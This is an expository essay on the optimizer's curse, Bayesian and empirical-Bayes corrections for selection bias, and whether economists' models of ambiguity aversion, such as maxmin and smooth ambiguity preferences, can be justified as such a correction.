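# Can ambiguity aversion be justified as a correction for selection under estimation error?

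## Why the best-looking option disappoints, and what ambiguity aversion is

People often choose between options by estimating what each is worth and taking the one with the highest estimate. Firms choose investment projects this way, charities choose programmes, and drug companies choose compounds for larger trials. The estimates contain errors, and the highest-rated option is often one whose estimate happens to be too high. Its true value therefore tends to fall short of its estimate, even if the estimators were not biased towards optimism. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

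In a separate literature, economists use the term "ambiguity aversion" for a preference for options with known odds over otherwise comparable options with unknown odds. They have long disagreed about whether this preference is a mistake. An option with unknown odds is usually also one whose value is hard to estimate, and such options are the most likely to reach the top of a ranking by luck. Someone who marks them down might therefore be correcting, knowingly or not, for a real statistical error. The strength of this defence of ambiguity aversion depends on how large the error is, how well the mark-down corrects it, and what other effects the mark-down has.

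### The theorem

Suppose a company can fund only one of N projects. Project i has true value μ_i, the company's estimate of that value is V_i, and the error in the estimate has standard deviation σ_i (its standard error). *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which gave the effect its name, defines the true value as the expected value that an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. This differs from the eventual profit, which also depends on luck. The estimate might come from a $50,000 consulting study, whereas the full calculation would cost millions.

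Assume that every estimate is unbiased, so that for any given set of true values, V_i averages out to μ_i. The company picks the project with the highest estimate. Call that project w, for winner, and the project with the highest true value b, for best. The theorem is that the expected disappointment, which is the average of V_w − μ_w, is never negative, whatever the true values are.

The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out step by step, needs one line with two inequalities:

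V_w − μ_w ≥ V_w − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The left inequality holds because b has the highest true value, so μ_b is at least μ_w. The right one holds because w has the highest estimate, so V_w is at least V_b. Which project is b depends only on the true values, not on the estimates, so V_b is an unbiased estimate and V_b − μ_b averages to zero over the errors. The quantity on the far left is never smaller than V_b − μ_b, so its average is at least zero. The argument does not require normal errors, independent errors or equally precise estimates.

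On average, disappointment equals the sum of the gaps in the two inequalities. The gap on the left, μ_b − μ_w, is the company's regret, the value it gives up by not choosing the best project. The gap on the right, V_w − V_b, is the lead of the winner's estimate over the best project's. Both are zero if the company is certain to pick b, and any chance that errors lift another project's estimate above b's makes expected disappointment strictly positive.

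Even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest one is too high on average. An estimate is unbiased if, for a project with a given true value, it would average out to that value. But the company has to infer the true values from the estimates, and the highest of many estimates is more likely to be too high than too low. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to make this inference, which pulls each estimate towards a prior expectation.

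### How large the disappointment is

In the simplest case, all the options are equally good and the estimation errors are independent and normal with the same standard deviation σ. With N options, the highest estimate is then the largest of N draws from a normal distribution. The expected disappointment is 0.56σ with two options, 0.85σ with three, 1.03σ with four and 1.54σ with ten, according to Smith and Winkler's table, which Ben-Haim reprints. If ten projects are each truly worth 10 million dollars and each estimate has a standard error of 2 million, the highest estimate will average about 13.1 million.

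The figure keeps growing as options are added, but more slowly. Under the same assumptions, it is about 2.5σ for a hundred options and about 3.2σ for a thousand. Disappointment also becomes close to certain. The winner's estimate falls below the true value only if all N estimates do, which has probability (1/2)^N, or one in eight with three options and about one in a thousand with ten.

The effect is smaller when the options' errors are shared, as they often are in real decisions. Rival plans for developing an oil field may all rest on the same estimate of how much oil is in the ground, and if that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good by a similar amount. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too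 high, and the chosen option is overestimated on average by half the fixed amount. If the errors are always the same, the chance is 50% and the average overestimate is zero. If the errors tend to go in opposite directions, the average overestimate is larger than when they are independent.

The same reasoning gives a simple formula for normal errors. If every pair of errors has the same positive correlation ρ, each error is the sum of a part common to all the options and a part of its own. The common part shifts all the estimates equally, so it doesn't affect which option wins, and it averages to zero. The expected disappointment comes only from the separate parts, which have standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it compared with uncorrelated errors.

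The other feature is that options differ in quality. When one is far better than the rest, it is usually chosen for its quality, and its estimate is then close to unbiased. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, but the disappointment figures they first published were too low. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they traced this to an error in their simulation model and published new figures, some of which are in this table. All amounts are in standard errors.

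| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

The curse shrinks slowly as the options' true values move apart. When they are one standard error apart, the company picks the best option nearly three times in four, but it still overestimates the value of its choice by more than half a standard error on average.

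### A wrong forecast and a wrong choice

Taking the highest estimate can disappoint without being a bad way to choose. When all the options are equally good, no choice can be a mistake, yet expected disappointment is greatest. Gelman (2026) says in *The optimizer's curse* that the optimizer need not be deciding badly, but a naive estimate of the result will be too optimistic.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, make the distinction exact for companies that try several versions of a product on randomly chosen customers and adopt the one that does best. They define two overestimates. The first, V_w − μ_w, is the winner's estimate minus its own true value, which is the disappointment already defined. The second, V_w − μ_b, is the winner's estimate minus the true value of the best option. The first minus the second is μ_b − μ_w, the regret. They point out that regret depends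 only on which option the company selects, not on its estimate of that option's value. A method can therefore greatly improve the estimate without changing the regret.

The two overestimates are easy to confuse, and Smith and Winkler seem to have done so in their original figures. For the three options one standard error apart, a direct calculation shows that the middle option, which is one standard error worse than the best, wins about 22% of the time. The worst option, which is two standard errors worse, wins about 5% of the time, so expected regret is about 0.32. Subtracting that from the corrected disappointment of 0.54 gives 0.22, the figure they printed in 2006. The other rows that are easy to check agree. Smith and Winkler do not describe the mistake in detail, but measuring the winner's estimate against the best option instead of the chosen one would produce these figures.

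Whether a correction can change the choice depends on whether the errors differ in size. Suppose all the standard errors equal σ. A cautious company might rank projects by a lower confidence bound, the estimate minus z standard errors, where z reflects how cautious it is. This subtracts the same zσ from every project, so the ranking stays the same. The company might instead use shrinkage, which moves each noisy estimate towards a prior mean. If its prior over true values has the same mean m0 and standard deviation τ for every project, all the estimates move the same fraction of the way to m0, and the ranking again stays the same. In both cases, the company can correct its forecast, but it still chooses the same project.

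When errors are unequal, a high estimate means less if it comes from a noisier source. Consider two equally valuable projects whose estimates have independent normal errors, one with a standard error of 1 and the other with a standard error of 4. Each has the higher estimate half the time. When the precise project does, its estimate is too high by about 0.2 on average; when the noisy one does, its estimate is too high by about 3.1. That excess is sixteen times as large, although the standard error is only four times as large. A rule that takes this into account will sometimes reverse a ranking. For example, an estimate of 12 with a standard error of 4 ranks above an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 1, but ranks below it, 8 to 9, once the company subtracts one standard error from each. Whether the reversal is an improvement depends on how widely the true values are spread, which can't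 be determined from the estimates alone.

An inflated forecast can also lead indirectly to a bad choice. Suppose the company with ten projects worth 10 million each could instead keep an existing product that it knows is worth 12 million. Discounting all ten projects equally doesn't change their order, but it lowers the winner's estimate from 13.1 million to about 10 million, so the company should keep the existing product. (The errors across all eleven options were never equal, because the company knows the existing product's value almost exactly.) Gelman's own example is similar. Chance puts the decision-maker in one of several situations, each with two options. Averaging the winners' estimates over the situations overstates the overall value, so anyone who uses that average to decide whether to enter those situations may choose badly.

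### Ellsberg's urn

The optimizer's curse concerns errors in estimated values, while ambiguity is uncertainty about which probabilities are right. Under risk, by contrast, the probabilities are known. The standard illustration of ambiguity is a thought experiment in Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The reader chooses between bets that pay 100 dollars or nothing, depending on the color of one ball drawn at random.

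| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| II | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| III | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| IV | 0 | 100 | 100 |

People very often choose I, the bet on red, over II, and the same people very often choose IV, the bet on black or yellow, over III. In both cases they know the chance of winning the bet they choose, which is one third for I and two thirds for IV.

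No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Suppose a person's probabilities for red, black and yellow are p_R, p_B and p_Y. Someone who wants the money and maximises expected utility prefers I to II only if p_R > p_B, and IV to III only if p_B + p_Y > p_R + p_Y. Subtracting p_Y from both sides of the second condition gives p_B > p_R, which contradicts the first. The contradiction holds whatever the size of the prize or the person's attitude to risk, because every bet has the same two outcomes.

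The choices break what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which he derived expected utility maximisation. Under this principle, a payment that two bets have in common should not affect the choice between them. Bets I and II pay the same as each other if the ball is yellow, and so do III and IV. If one ignores the yellow column, the two pairs of bets are identical. Ellsberg gathered his evidence by informally asking people, but he also cited a 1960 experiment by the economist John Chipman, whose results he thought favoured his hypotheses. Ellsberg was struck that many thoughtful people, among whom he counted Savage, kept to their choices after he had shown them the conflict.

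Economists often describe such people with maxmin expected utility, a rule that scores each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions and picks the option with the highest score. If the set covers every mixture the urn might hold, the worst-case chances of winning are one third for bet I, zero for II, one third for III and two thirds for IV, so the rule picks I over II and IV over III. Ellsberg thought this rule too extreme for most situations and suggested using a weighted average of the worst case and a best estimate.

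Ellsberg thought ambiguity depends on how much information a person has about the likelihood of events, and how reliable and consistent that information is. Where all the information comes from samples, he expected ambiguity to fall as the sample grows. Standard errors also shrink as the sample grows, so a rule that penalises ambiguity will often mark down the same options as a rule that penalises large standard errors.

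Ellsberg also imagined a critic raising the objection that any defence of ambiguity aversion has to meet: "Why are you double-counting the 'worst' possibilities?" A person's best estimate already includes the bad cases at their proper weight, so giving them extra weight looks like an error. Ellsberg's reply is that the best estimate rests on very little information, and that extra caution favours actions whose value does not depend much on getting the probabilities right. The optimizer's curse suggests another reply. When someone picks the option with the highest estimate from among many, that estimate is too high on average, so marking it down does not double-count anything. But if the person has already properly corrected the estimate for selection, this second reply fails and the critic's objection is as strong as before.

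The urn choice involves no such error. The person compares two bets, the information about black and yellow is symmetrical, and no search through noisy estimates has made the bet on black look best. So people who prefer red are not adjusting for selection in this choice, however the habit formed.

### What "justified as a correction" could mean

Someone who defends ambiguity aversion as a correction may have any of three claims in mind, and they need different evidence.

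The claim may be about forecasting, meaning that the rule's score for its chosen option equals that option's true value on average. This requires lowering the score by the right amount, not just by enough to avoid disappointment. A company that values every project at minus a billion dollars will never be disappointed, but it will have learned nothing about its projects. It is also doubtful that ambiguity-averse people are forecasting when they mark an option down. The person Ellsberg describes does not expect the worst, and only acts as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than the best estimates imply.

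A stronger claim is that the rule reduces regret by selecting options with higher true values. Forecast accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A badly calibrated score can still rank the options correctly, and a company with a perfectly calibrated forecast of the winner's value may make the same choice it would have made without one. The claim can be true only where some options' estimates are noisier than others, or where a well-understood alternative is available alongside a group of poorly understood ones.

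The weakest claim is that ambiguity aversion is a taste, a dislike of unknown odds in themselves, that happens to help people who often choose among many options with noisy estimates. This might explain why the taste persists, or make it less regrettable. It would not be a reason to follow the taste where there has been no selection, as in Ellsberg's urn, or where a direct statistical correction is available and works better.

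A rule that selects better options on average may still have other faults, and critics of ambiguity aversion have concentrated on two requirements that it might break. Dynamic consistency requires that a plan judged best in advance is still judged best when the time comes to carry it out. Dominance requires never choosing a dominated option, meaning one for which some alternative is at least as good in every state of the world and better in some. Ellsberg accepted this second requirement for his own proposal. He denied that a cautious person throws utility away, as someone would, in his example, by choosing strongly dominated strategies.

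## The correction that Bayes' rule prescribes

Smith and Winkler's remedy requires both the estimates and a view of what options of this kind are usually worth. Suppose the company knows from long experience that the true values of such projects follow a normal distribution with mean m0 and standard deviation τ, which serves as its prior. Suppose also that the estimation errors are independent and normal. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the estimates into a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible true value given the estimates. The company then ranks the projects by their posterior means.

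### The formula

For a single project, the posterior density of μ is proportional to the prior density of μ times the density of the estimate V given μ:

exp(−(μ − m0)²/2τ²) × exp(−(V − μ)²/2σ²)

Both exponents are quadratic in μ, so the posterior is also normal. Its mean lies at its peak, where (μ − m0)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ². Solving for μ gives

E[μ | V] = wV + (1 − w)m0, with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

(From here on, w is this weight, not the winning project.) The corrected value is a weighted average of the estimate and the prior mean. If the error is small compared with the spread of true values, w is close to 1 and the estimate hardly changes. If the error is large, w is close to 0 and the corrected value is only slightly above the prior mean.

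If the prior has mean 0 and τ = 1, a project with an estimate of 2 and a standard error of 0.5 has w = 1/1.25 = 0.8 and a corrected value of 1.6. A second project with an estimate of 3 and a standard error of 2 has w = 1/5 = 0.2 and a corrected value of 0.6, so the correction reverses the ranking. The posterior variances, wσ², are 0.2 and 0.8. The difference between the two true values therefore has a posterior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, which leaves the second project a 16% chance of being better.

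### Why the average disappointment is zero

Write m̂_i for the posterior mean of option i, and let k be the option the company chooses. The company chooses on the basis of the estimates, so once they are known, k is known too and m̂_k is a fixed number. Therefore

E[μ_k − m̂_k | V] = E[μ_k | V] − m̂_k = 0

This holds for every possible set of estimates, so it holds on average over all of them. The proof, which *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) sets out line by line, doesn't depend on how the company picks k. The company could pick the project with the highest posterior mean, the one with the highest raw estimate or the first project alphabetically, and m̂_k would still be right on average. The proof doesn't need normal distributions, but it does need a correct prior, meaning that the true values come from the distribution the company assumes.

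A similar argument applies to the choice itself. Let k be the option with the highest posterior mean and j the option that some other rule picks from the same estimates. Then the average of μ_k − μ_j equals the average of m̂_k − m̂_j, which can't be negative. So no other rule, however cautious, does better on average. If the company has the right prior and has already used it, adding a penalty for poorly known options, as ambiguity aversion does, can't improve its choice on average and may make it worse.

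The theorem that the highest estimate disappoints is still true. It holds the true values fixed and averages only over the estimation errors, whereas the zero-disappointment result also averages over the true values. The posterior means can be far from any one set of true values. With m0 = 0 and w = 0.2, a project truly worth 3 gets a corrected value of 0.6 on average. The company underrates exceptional projects and overrates poor ones, and these errors cancel when averaged over the prior. Smith and Winkler defend this on the ground that the company knows the estimates but not the true values.

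*Selective Inference*, a set of lecture notes by García Rasines, quotes the statistician A. P. Dawid's general statement from 1994 that for a Bayesian, "no further adjustment for selection is required". The posterior already takes account of all the data, and looking at an option because its estimate is high adds none. The notes also describe a challenge by the statistician Daniel Yekutieli. Whether it applies depends on what one wants to estimate. Suppose a university sees exam grades only for the students it admitted. It can use the ordinary posterior to estimate each admitted student's ability, but to estimate the average ability at the school they came from, it has to allow for the missing grades. A company choosing among projects is in the first position. But if it bases its prior on past proposals that survived a screening committee, it is in the second, and without an adjustment it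 will set m0 too high.

### Many options

The shrinkage formula doesn't contain N, the number of options, but the markdown it applies to the highest estimate grows with N, as disappointment does. This is because the markdown is (1 − w)(V − m0), which is larger for higher estimates, and the highest estimate rises with N. If all the errors have the same standard deviation, the estimates have a variance of τ² + σ² around m0. Let c_N be the average of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten draws. The highest estimate is then c_N√(τ² + σ²) above m0 on average, and the average markdown is c_Nσ²/√(τ² + σ²). With τ = σ = 1 and m0 = 0, w is one half and the figures are as follows.

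| Number of options | Average highest estimate | Average markdown | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The company does not need to know how many options there were to make this correction. A director who knows the prior and the standard error, but hears only the winner's estimate, would mark it down by the same amount. Searching through more options is still worthwhile in this example, because the winner's true value rises with the number of options, though only half as fast as its estimate.

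With equal errors, as in the table, the correction changes only the forecast, but when errors are unequal, the choice itself can go badly wrong. Suppose a raffle winner may pick one prize. One is a book worth 10 to her, and she estimates its value with a standard error of 1. The rest are widgets worth 1 each, and she estimates their values with a standard error of 4. If the errors are normal and independent and she takes the prize with the highest estimate, she picks a widget 13% of the time when there are 10 widgets, 68% of the time when there are 100, and more than 99% of the time when there are 1,000. With about 50 widgets, the highest widget estimate averages 10, the book's true value.

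Unequal noise does this damage only if the noisy options are numerous enough, or close enough in value to the best option, for errors to make one of them look better. If she could judge widgets as accurately as books, the highest of 1,000 widget estimates would average only 4.2 and she would almost always take the book. Shrinkage solves the raffle problem without requiring an exact prior. With m0 = 1 and τ = 2, a typical highest estimate among 1,000 widgets falls from 14.0 to 3.6, while an estimate of 10 for the book falls to 8.2. The book still ranks higher for any τ up to about 5.7.

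### Other shapes of distribution

If the errors are normal, a more general formula gives the posterior mean for any prior. Let f(V) be the density of the estimates across all the options. Tweedie's formula is

E[μ | V] = V + σ² × d/dV log f(V)

The density f(V) is the average, over the prior, of the normal density of V given μ. Differentiating that normal density with respect to V multiplies it by (μ − V)/σ². The derivative of f(V) is therefore f(V) times (E[μ | V] − V)/σ², and rearranging gives the formula. In the upper tail, where higher estimates are rarer, log f slopes downwards, so the correction is negative. With a normal prior, the slope is −(V − m0)/(τ² + σ²), which reproduces the shrinkage formula.

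The prior does not appear in the formula, so a company with many estimates can estimate f directly from their distribution. Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), which credits Herbert Robbins with first reporting the formula in 1956, uses it this way. As García Rasines describes it, the procedure is to sort the estimates into bins, count the estimates in each bin, fit a smooth curve to the logarithm of the counts and read off its slope. Efron tested it on 1,000 simulated options whose true values followed an exponential distribution with mean 1, with errors of standard deviation 1. Over 100 repetitions, the twenty highest estimates were about 1 too high on average, and the correction removed almost all of the excess. Geneticists have the same problem when they pick the gene variants with the largest measured effects, and *Review and further developments in statistical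 corrections for Winner’s Curse* includes Tweedie's formula among the remedies.

The markdown for an extreme estimate depends on the upper tail of the true values. With a normal prior, the markdown is proportional to the estimate's distance from m0. With Efron's exponential true values, it levels off at σ². If very high true values are even more common, so that f falls off like 1/V², the markdown is about 2σ²/V, and the most extreme estimates need almost no correction.

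The opposite case, in which the errors have heavier tails than the true values, is more troublesome. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated 50 firms. Each firm had a skill of 0 or 1, and its performance was its skill plus an amount of luck that stayed fixed over time. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth. The share of skilled firms kept rising when luck was normally distributed, but when luck followed a very heavy-tailed t-distribution, the share rose at first and then fell back towards its starting value of one half.

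Bayes' rule explains the reversal. If the two skill levels are equally common, a firm with a performance of 2 has an 82% chance of being skilled under normal luck and a 71% chance under Denrell and colleagues' heavy-tailed luck. The figures are 99% and 60% for a performance of 5, and almost 100% and 53% for a performance of 20. When luck has heavy tails, a spectacular result almost always comes from extreme luck, so it is very weak evidence of skill. The best choice is then an option with a fairly high estimate rather than the highest. With equal standard errors, the normal shrinkage formula still leaves the highest estimate on top, because it shrinks every estimate by the same fraction. Fresh evidence helps more. When Denrell and colleagues drew each firm's luck anew in every period, selection raised the share of skilled firms under both distributions.

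### Where the prior comes from

Ben-Haim grants that choosing by posterior means removes the curse if the distributions are right, but he asks, "where do you get these pdf's?" (probability density functions). This question matters more under selection. In ordinary estimation, a statistician who knows little can use a very wide prior, which barely affects the answer. Under selection, García Rasines points out, a very wide prior amounts to a strong claim that the true values are so far apart that the winner needs no correction. Senn (2008) rebuilt Dawid's argument as a model with several levels and found a "disturbing dependence" of the conclusions on the choice of prior. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, notes that a normal prior which looks vague about one drug's effect is extremely precise about the distribution of effects across drugs. Learning that distribution so precisely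 from data would take at least dozens of true effects, and perhaps thousands.

The two projects from the start of this section illustrate the loss from using a wrong prior. One has an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 0.5, and the other has an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 2. Suppose the correct prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the projects are worth 1.6 and 0.6 on average, but the company assumes a different prior.

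| Assumed prior | Score of precise project | Score of noisy project | Average true value of choice | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, τ = 1 (correct) | 1.60 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 0 |
| Mean 1, τ = 1 | 1.80 | 1.40 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| Mean 2, τ = 1 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Mean 0, τ = 2 | 1.88 | 1.50 | 1.60 | 0.28 |
| Mean 0, τ = 3 | 1.95 | 2.08 | 0.60 | 1.48 |

A moderately optimistic prior makes the forecast slightly worse but doesn't change which project the company chooses. A very optimistic prior does change the choice, and the company loses a full unit of value, more than half of what it could have had. Inflating the prior mean raises the noisy project's score the most, because that score consists mostly of the prior mean. Underestimating the noise has much the same effect as overestimating τ. If the company thinks the noisy estimate has a standard error of 0.75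 instead of 2, the noisy project's corrected value is 1.92 and that project ranks first.

An overly pessimistic prior can also lead to the worse choice. Under the correct prior, an option with an estimate of 5 and a standard error of 2 is worth 1.0, and one with an estimate of 1 and a standard error of 0.5 is worth 0.8. A company that assumes a prior mean of −1 values them at 0.2 and 0.6, so it chooses the second option even though the first is better.

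A more radical objection is that in the hardest cases σ and τ have no sensible values. A charity might value a health programme by extrapolating from one trial in a place where the disease was far more severe and applying rough discounts for the differences. Its estimate has no standard error in the ordinary sense, and nobody has a record of the true values of comparable programmes. On this view, a correction built on invented inputs gives false comfort, and the charity would do better to look at several models or ask experts. A correction with invented inputs does lose the guarantee of zero disappointment. But that is no reason to leave the estimate uncorrected, which amounts to assuming an infinite τ.

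Ben-Haim proposes doing without a prior. In his info-gap analysis, the decision-maker sets a value v_c that the choice must reach, then picks the option whose estimate could be too high by the most standard errors without its true value falling below v_c. An option's score is therefore (V − v_c)/σ, the largest z at which its lower confidence bound still meets the requirement. With v_c = 0, the precise project scores 4 and the noisy one 1.5. With v_c = 1.8, they score 0.4 and 0.6, and the order reverses. The method replaces one judgement with another, since the ranking now depends partly on v_c, as it did on the prior. It still needs the standard errors, or at least their relative sizes, and it doesn't forecast the winner's value.

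### Estimating the prior from the options

The usual reply to Ben-Haim's question is empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the options themselves. If every estimate has error variance σ², the estimates should have a variance of about τ² + σ², so subtracting σ² from their observed variance gives an estimate of τ². Their average gives an estimate of m0.

A puzzle in the comments under the web essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* is a good test of this correction. Ten boxes contain gold coins, and one is accurately labelled 50. The other nine labels show the number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Each of these nine boxes holds 45 coins. Their labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. The dice account for 66.5 of the variance, which leaves 5.0 for τ². With these figures the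 label of 60 shrinks to 49.4, just below 50, so the method correctly picks the box with 50 coins.

However, a variance calculated from nine numbers is imprecise, and this one has a standard error of about 36. If the estimate of τ² had come out at 40, the 60 would have shrunk only to 52.9 and the method would have picked the wrong box. Empirical Bayes works best when there are hundreds of options, which is also when the curse is worst.

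Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, applied the method to a real series of choices. Over eight rounds, they tested new instructions for a mental-health chatbot on randomly assigned users and usually adopted the version with the largest measured rise in the share of users who returned the next day. The measured gains compounded to 29.4%. They then fitted a normal prior to all 19 versions they had tried, including those they did not adopt, and got a mean gain of 1.02% and a τ of 1.88%, against an average standard error of 3.05%. After shrinkage, the total gain was 13.2%. The largest measured gain, 6.53% with a standard error of 3.07%, shrank to 2.53%. A more precisely measured gain of 5.12% shrank to 2.56%, which is slightly higher. Because they applied the correction after making the choices, it could improve only their forecast of the gains.

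Their margin of error treats the fitted prior as exact, but 19 versions are too few to justify that. If we keep their mean and vary τ from 1% to 3%, the corrected value of that largest gain rises from about 1.5% to 3.7%. The evidence that it was a gain is therefore less sensitive to τ than any particular estimate of its size. They also ran a parametric bootstrap, in which they simulated testing and choosing under the fitted prior, measured how far the winners' estimates were too high, and subtracted the excess. This gave a total of 11.1%, though it relies on the same fitted prior.

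In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman mentions two remedies that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu studied in 2007, independently of Smith and Winkler. One is the parametric bootstrap, and the other is a hierarchical model, which Smith and Winkler also use. In a hierarchical model, the company treats m0 and τ as unknown too and gives them priors, so the estimates can correct a bad starting guess. Suppose it guesses that m0 is 2, with a standard deviation of 1, when m0 is really 0. If τ and σ are both known to be 1, ten estimates bring its value for m0 down to 0.33 on average. These priors still matter, though, and Senn cites the statistician Jack Good's warning that handling them honestly is harder than many people suppose. Hayashi (2025) found the results sensitive to them, and so built a model, based on Efron's method, that avoids specifying them.

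All these methods assume that the options belong to one group, which Efron formulates as independent draws of their true values from one hidden prior. The raffle violates this assumption. Someone who fits a single normal prior to 1,000 widgets and a book will get m0 of about 1 and τ of about 0.3, and conclude that the prizes hardly differ in value. The book's estimate of 10 then shrinks to about 1.7. The book still ranks above the widgets, so the choice is right, but the forecast is far too low. A separate prior for books would fix this, if there were other books to learn from. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) develops another approach for online testing platforms, in which the amount of shrinkage varies between experiments.

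One correction to the forecast needs no prior. If the company can get a second unbiased estimate of each option, with errors independent of the first, it can use the first set to choose and the second to forecast. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that the average disappointment is then zero whatever the true values are, because errors in the second set did not affect the choice. The drawback is that the company chooses using only part of its information.

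If the company has no second estimate, and its options are too few or too varied to estimate a prior from, it can still check how much the prior matters. In the example with estimates of 2 and 3, the precise project ranks higher for any prior mean below about 1.7 if τ is 1, and for any τ below about 2.7 if the mean is 0. If the precise project ranks higher under every prior the company finds plausible, the company can choose it without settling on one prior. If it ranks higher under only some of them, the choice depends on a prior that the company has no good way to determine, and its uncertainty about which prior is right is itself a form of ambiguity.

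## Do the ambiguity models reproduce the correction?

The company may face ambiguity about what each project is worth given its estimate, or about which prior describes projects of this kind. Economists' models of ambiguity aversion can represent either kind of ambiguity. They start from axioms about preferences, not from estimation error, and the user has to supply the uncertain probabilities. In the simplest application, the company has no prior and knows only the estimate V_i for project i and the standard deviation σ_i of its normal error. Its utility is the project's true value.

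### Maxmin expected utility

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) derived the worst-case rule from axioms about preferences over acts. An act assigns a lottery with known odds to each state of the world. Three of the axioms are familiar from expected utility theory: preferences are complete and transitive, they are continuous, and an act whose lottery is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.

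The other two axioms replace the independence axiom of expected utility. Under certainty-independence, if f is better than g, it stays better after one mixes both, in the same proportions, with a constant act, which gives the same lottery in every state. Under uncertainty aversion, if f and g are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Someone facing Ellsberg's urn may be indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow. If a fair coin decides which color to bet on, the chance of winning is one third whatever the urn holds, and uncertainty aversion allows this person to prefer the coin to either bet.

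Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a preference satisfies these five axioms exactly when there is a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probability distributions such that the person ranks acts by

J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

A sixth axiom, that the person is not indifferent between all acts, makes C unique. The theorem determines the form of the rule but puts few restrictions on C. C may even contain a single distribution, which makes the rule ordinary expected utility. Whether maxmin marks down noisy estimates therefore depends on how the user builds C.

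Finance researchers have built it from standard errors. Garlappi, Uppal and Wang (2007), in *Portfolio Selection with Parameter and Model Uncertainty*, put a confidence interval around each estimated return and had the investor minimise over the intervals. If the company does the same, C contains every distribution under which each project's expected value lies within z standard errors of its estimate. The lowest expected value of project i is then

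V_i − zσ_i

which is the lower confidence bound. Ben-Haim reaches the same expression as a step in his info-gap analysis. He also offers an alternative to separate intervals, an ellipsoid that excludes the case in which every estimate is far too high at once. For a company that funds one project, the ellipsoid changes nothing, because the worst case puts all the error on that project. It matters if the company can split its budget. With separate intervals, a budget spread over four projects with equal standard errors still loses zσ. With an ellipsoid of radius z and independent errors it loses zσ/2, so the company has a reason to diversify.

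### The smooth model

Maxmin gives full weight to the worst distribution in C, even if that distribution is barely plausible. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed averaging over the distributions instead. The person has a probability M over the possible distributions P, and ranks acts by

E_M[φ(E_P[u(f)])]

The inner part is the expected utility of the act if P is right. The person applies the function φ to these expected utilities before averaging them. If φ is linear, the formula reduces to expected utility. If φ is concave, the person dislikes not knowing which expected utility is correct.

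In an April 2003 draft of the paper, Klibanoff and colleagues derived the formula from three assumptions. The first is that the person maximises expected utility with the function u for lotteries with known odds. The second is that they do the same for bets on which distribution is right, but perhaps with a different function v. The third connects the two by treating an act as a bet that pays, under each P, the sure amount the person would accept in place of the act if P were right. The function φ is then v applied to the inverse of u, so ambiguity aversion means being more averse to uncertainty about the odds than to risk with known odds. In their example, someone guesses that a particular expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed, and treats that guess more cautiously than a 20% chance in a lottery.

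The calculation is easiest with φ(x) = −e^(−θx), where θ measures the strength of the aversion. Apart from the neutral straight line and its ambiguity-loving mirror image, this is the only form under which adding the same amount of utility to every outcome of two acts never changes their ranking. Suppose the company believes that project i's true value is normally distributed around V_i with standard deviation σ_i. The average of e^(−θμ) is then e^(−θV + θ²σ²/2), and the sure value that gives the same result is

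V_i − θσ_i²/2

*Mutual Fund Theorem for Ambiguity-Averse Investors and the Optimality of the Market* (Hara and Honda, 2016) uses a similar combination of exponential and normal assumptions to study portfolios. As θ goes to infinity, the smooth model approaches maxmin over the distributions that M treats as possible. With a normal M, that limit is not finite, because a normal distribution has no lowest value. The maxmin score above is finite only because the distribution is cut off at z standard errors.

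### Variational and multiplier preferences

A third family keeps the worst case but makes implausible distributions expensive. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, characterised people who rank acts by

min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + c(p) }

This is often described as a game against an adversary who picks p to hurt the decision-maker but incurs a penalty c(p). If c is zero inside a set C and infinite outside it, the rule is maxmin. Multiplier preferences, which the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced in 2001 for people who don't fully trust their model, set c(p) = R(p‖q)/θ. The distribution q is the person's best guess, and R is relative entropy, the average under p of log(p/q), which measures how far p is from q.

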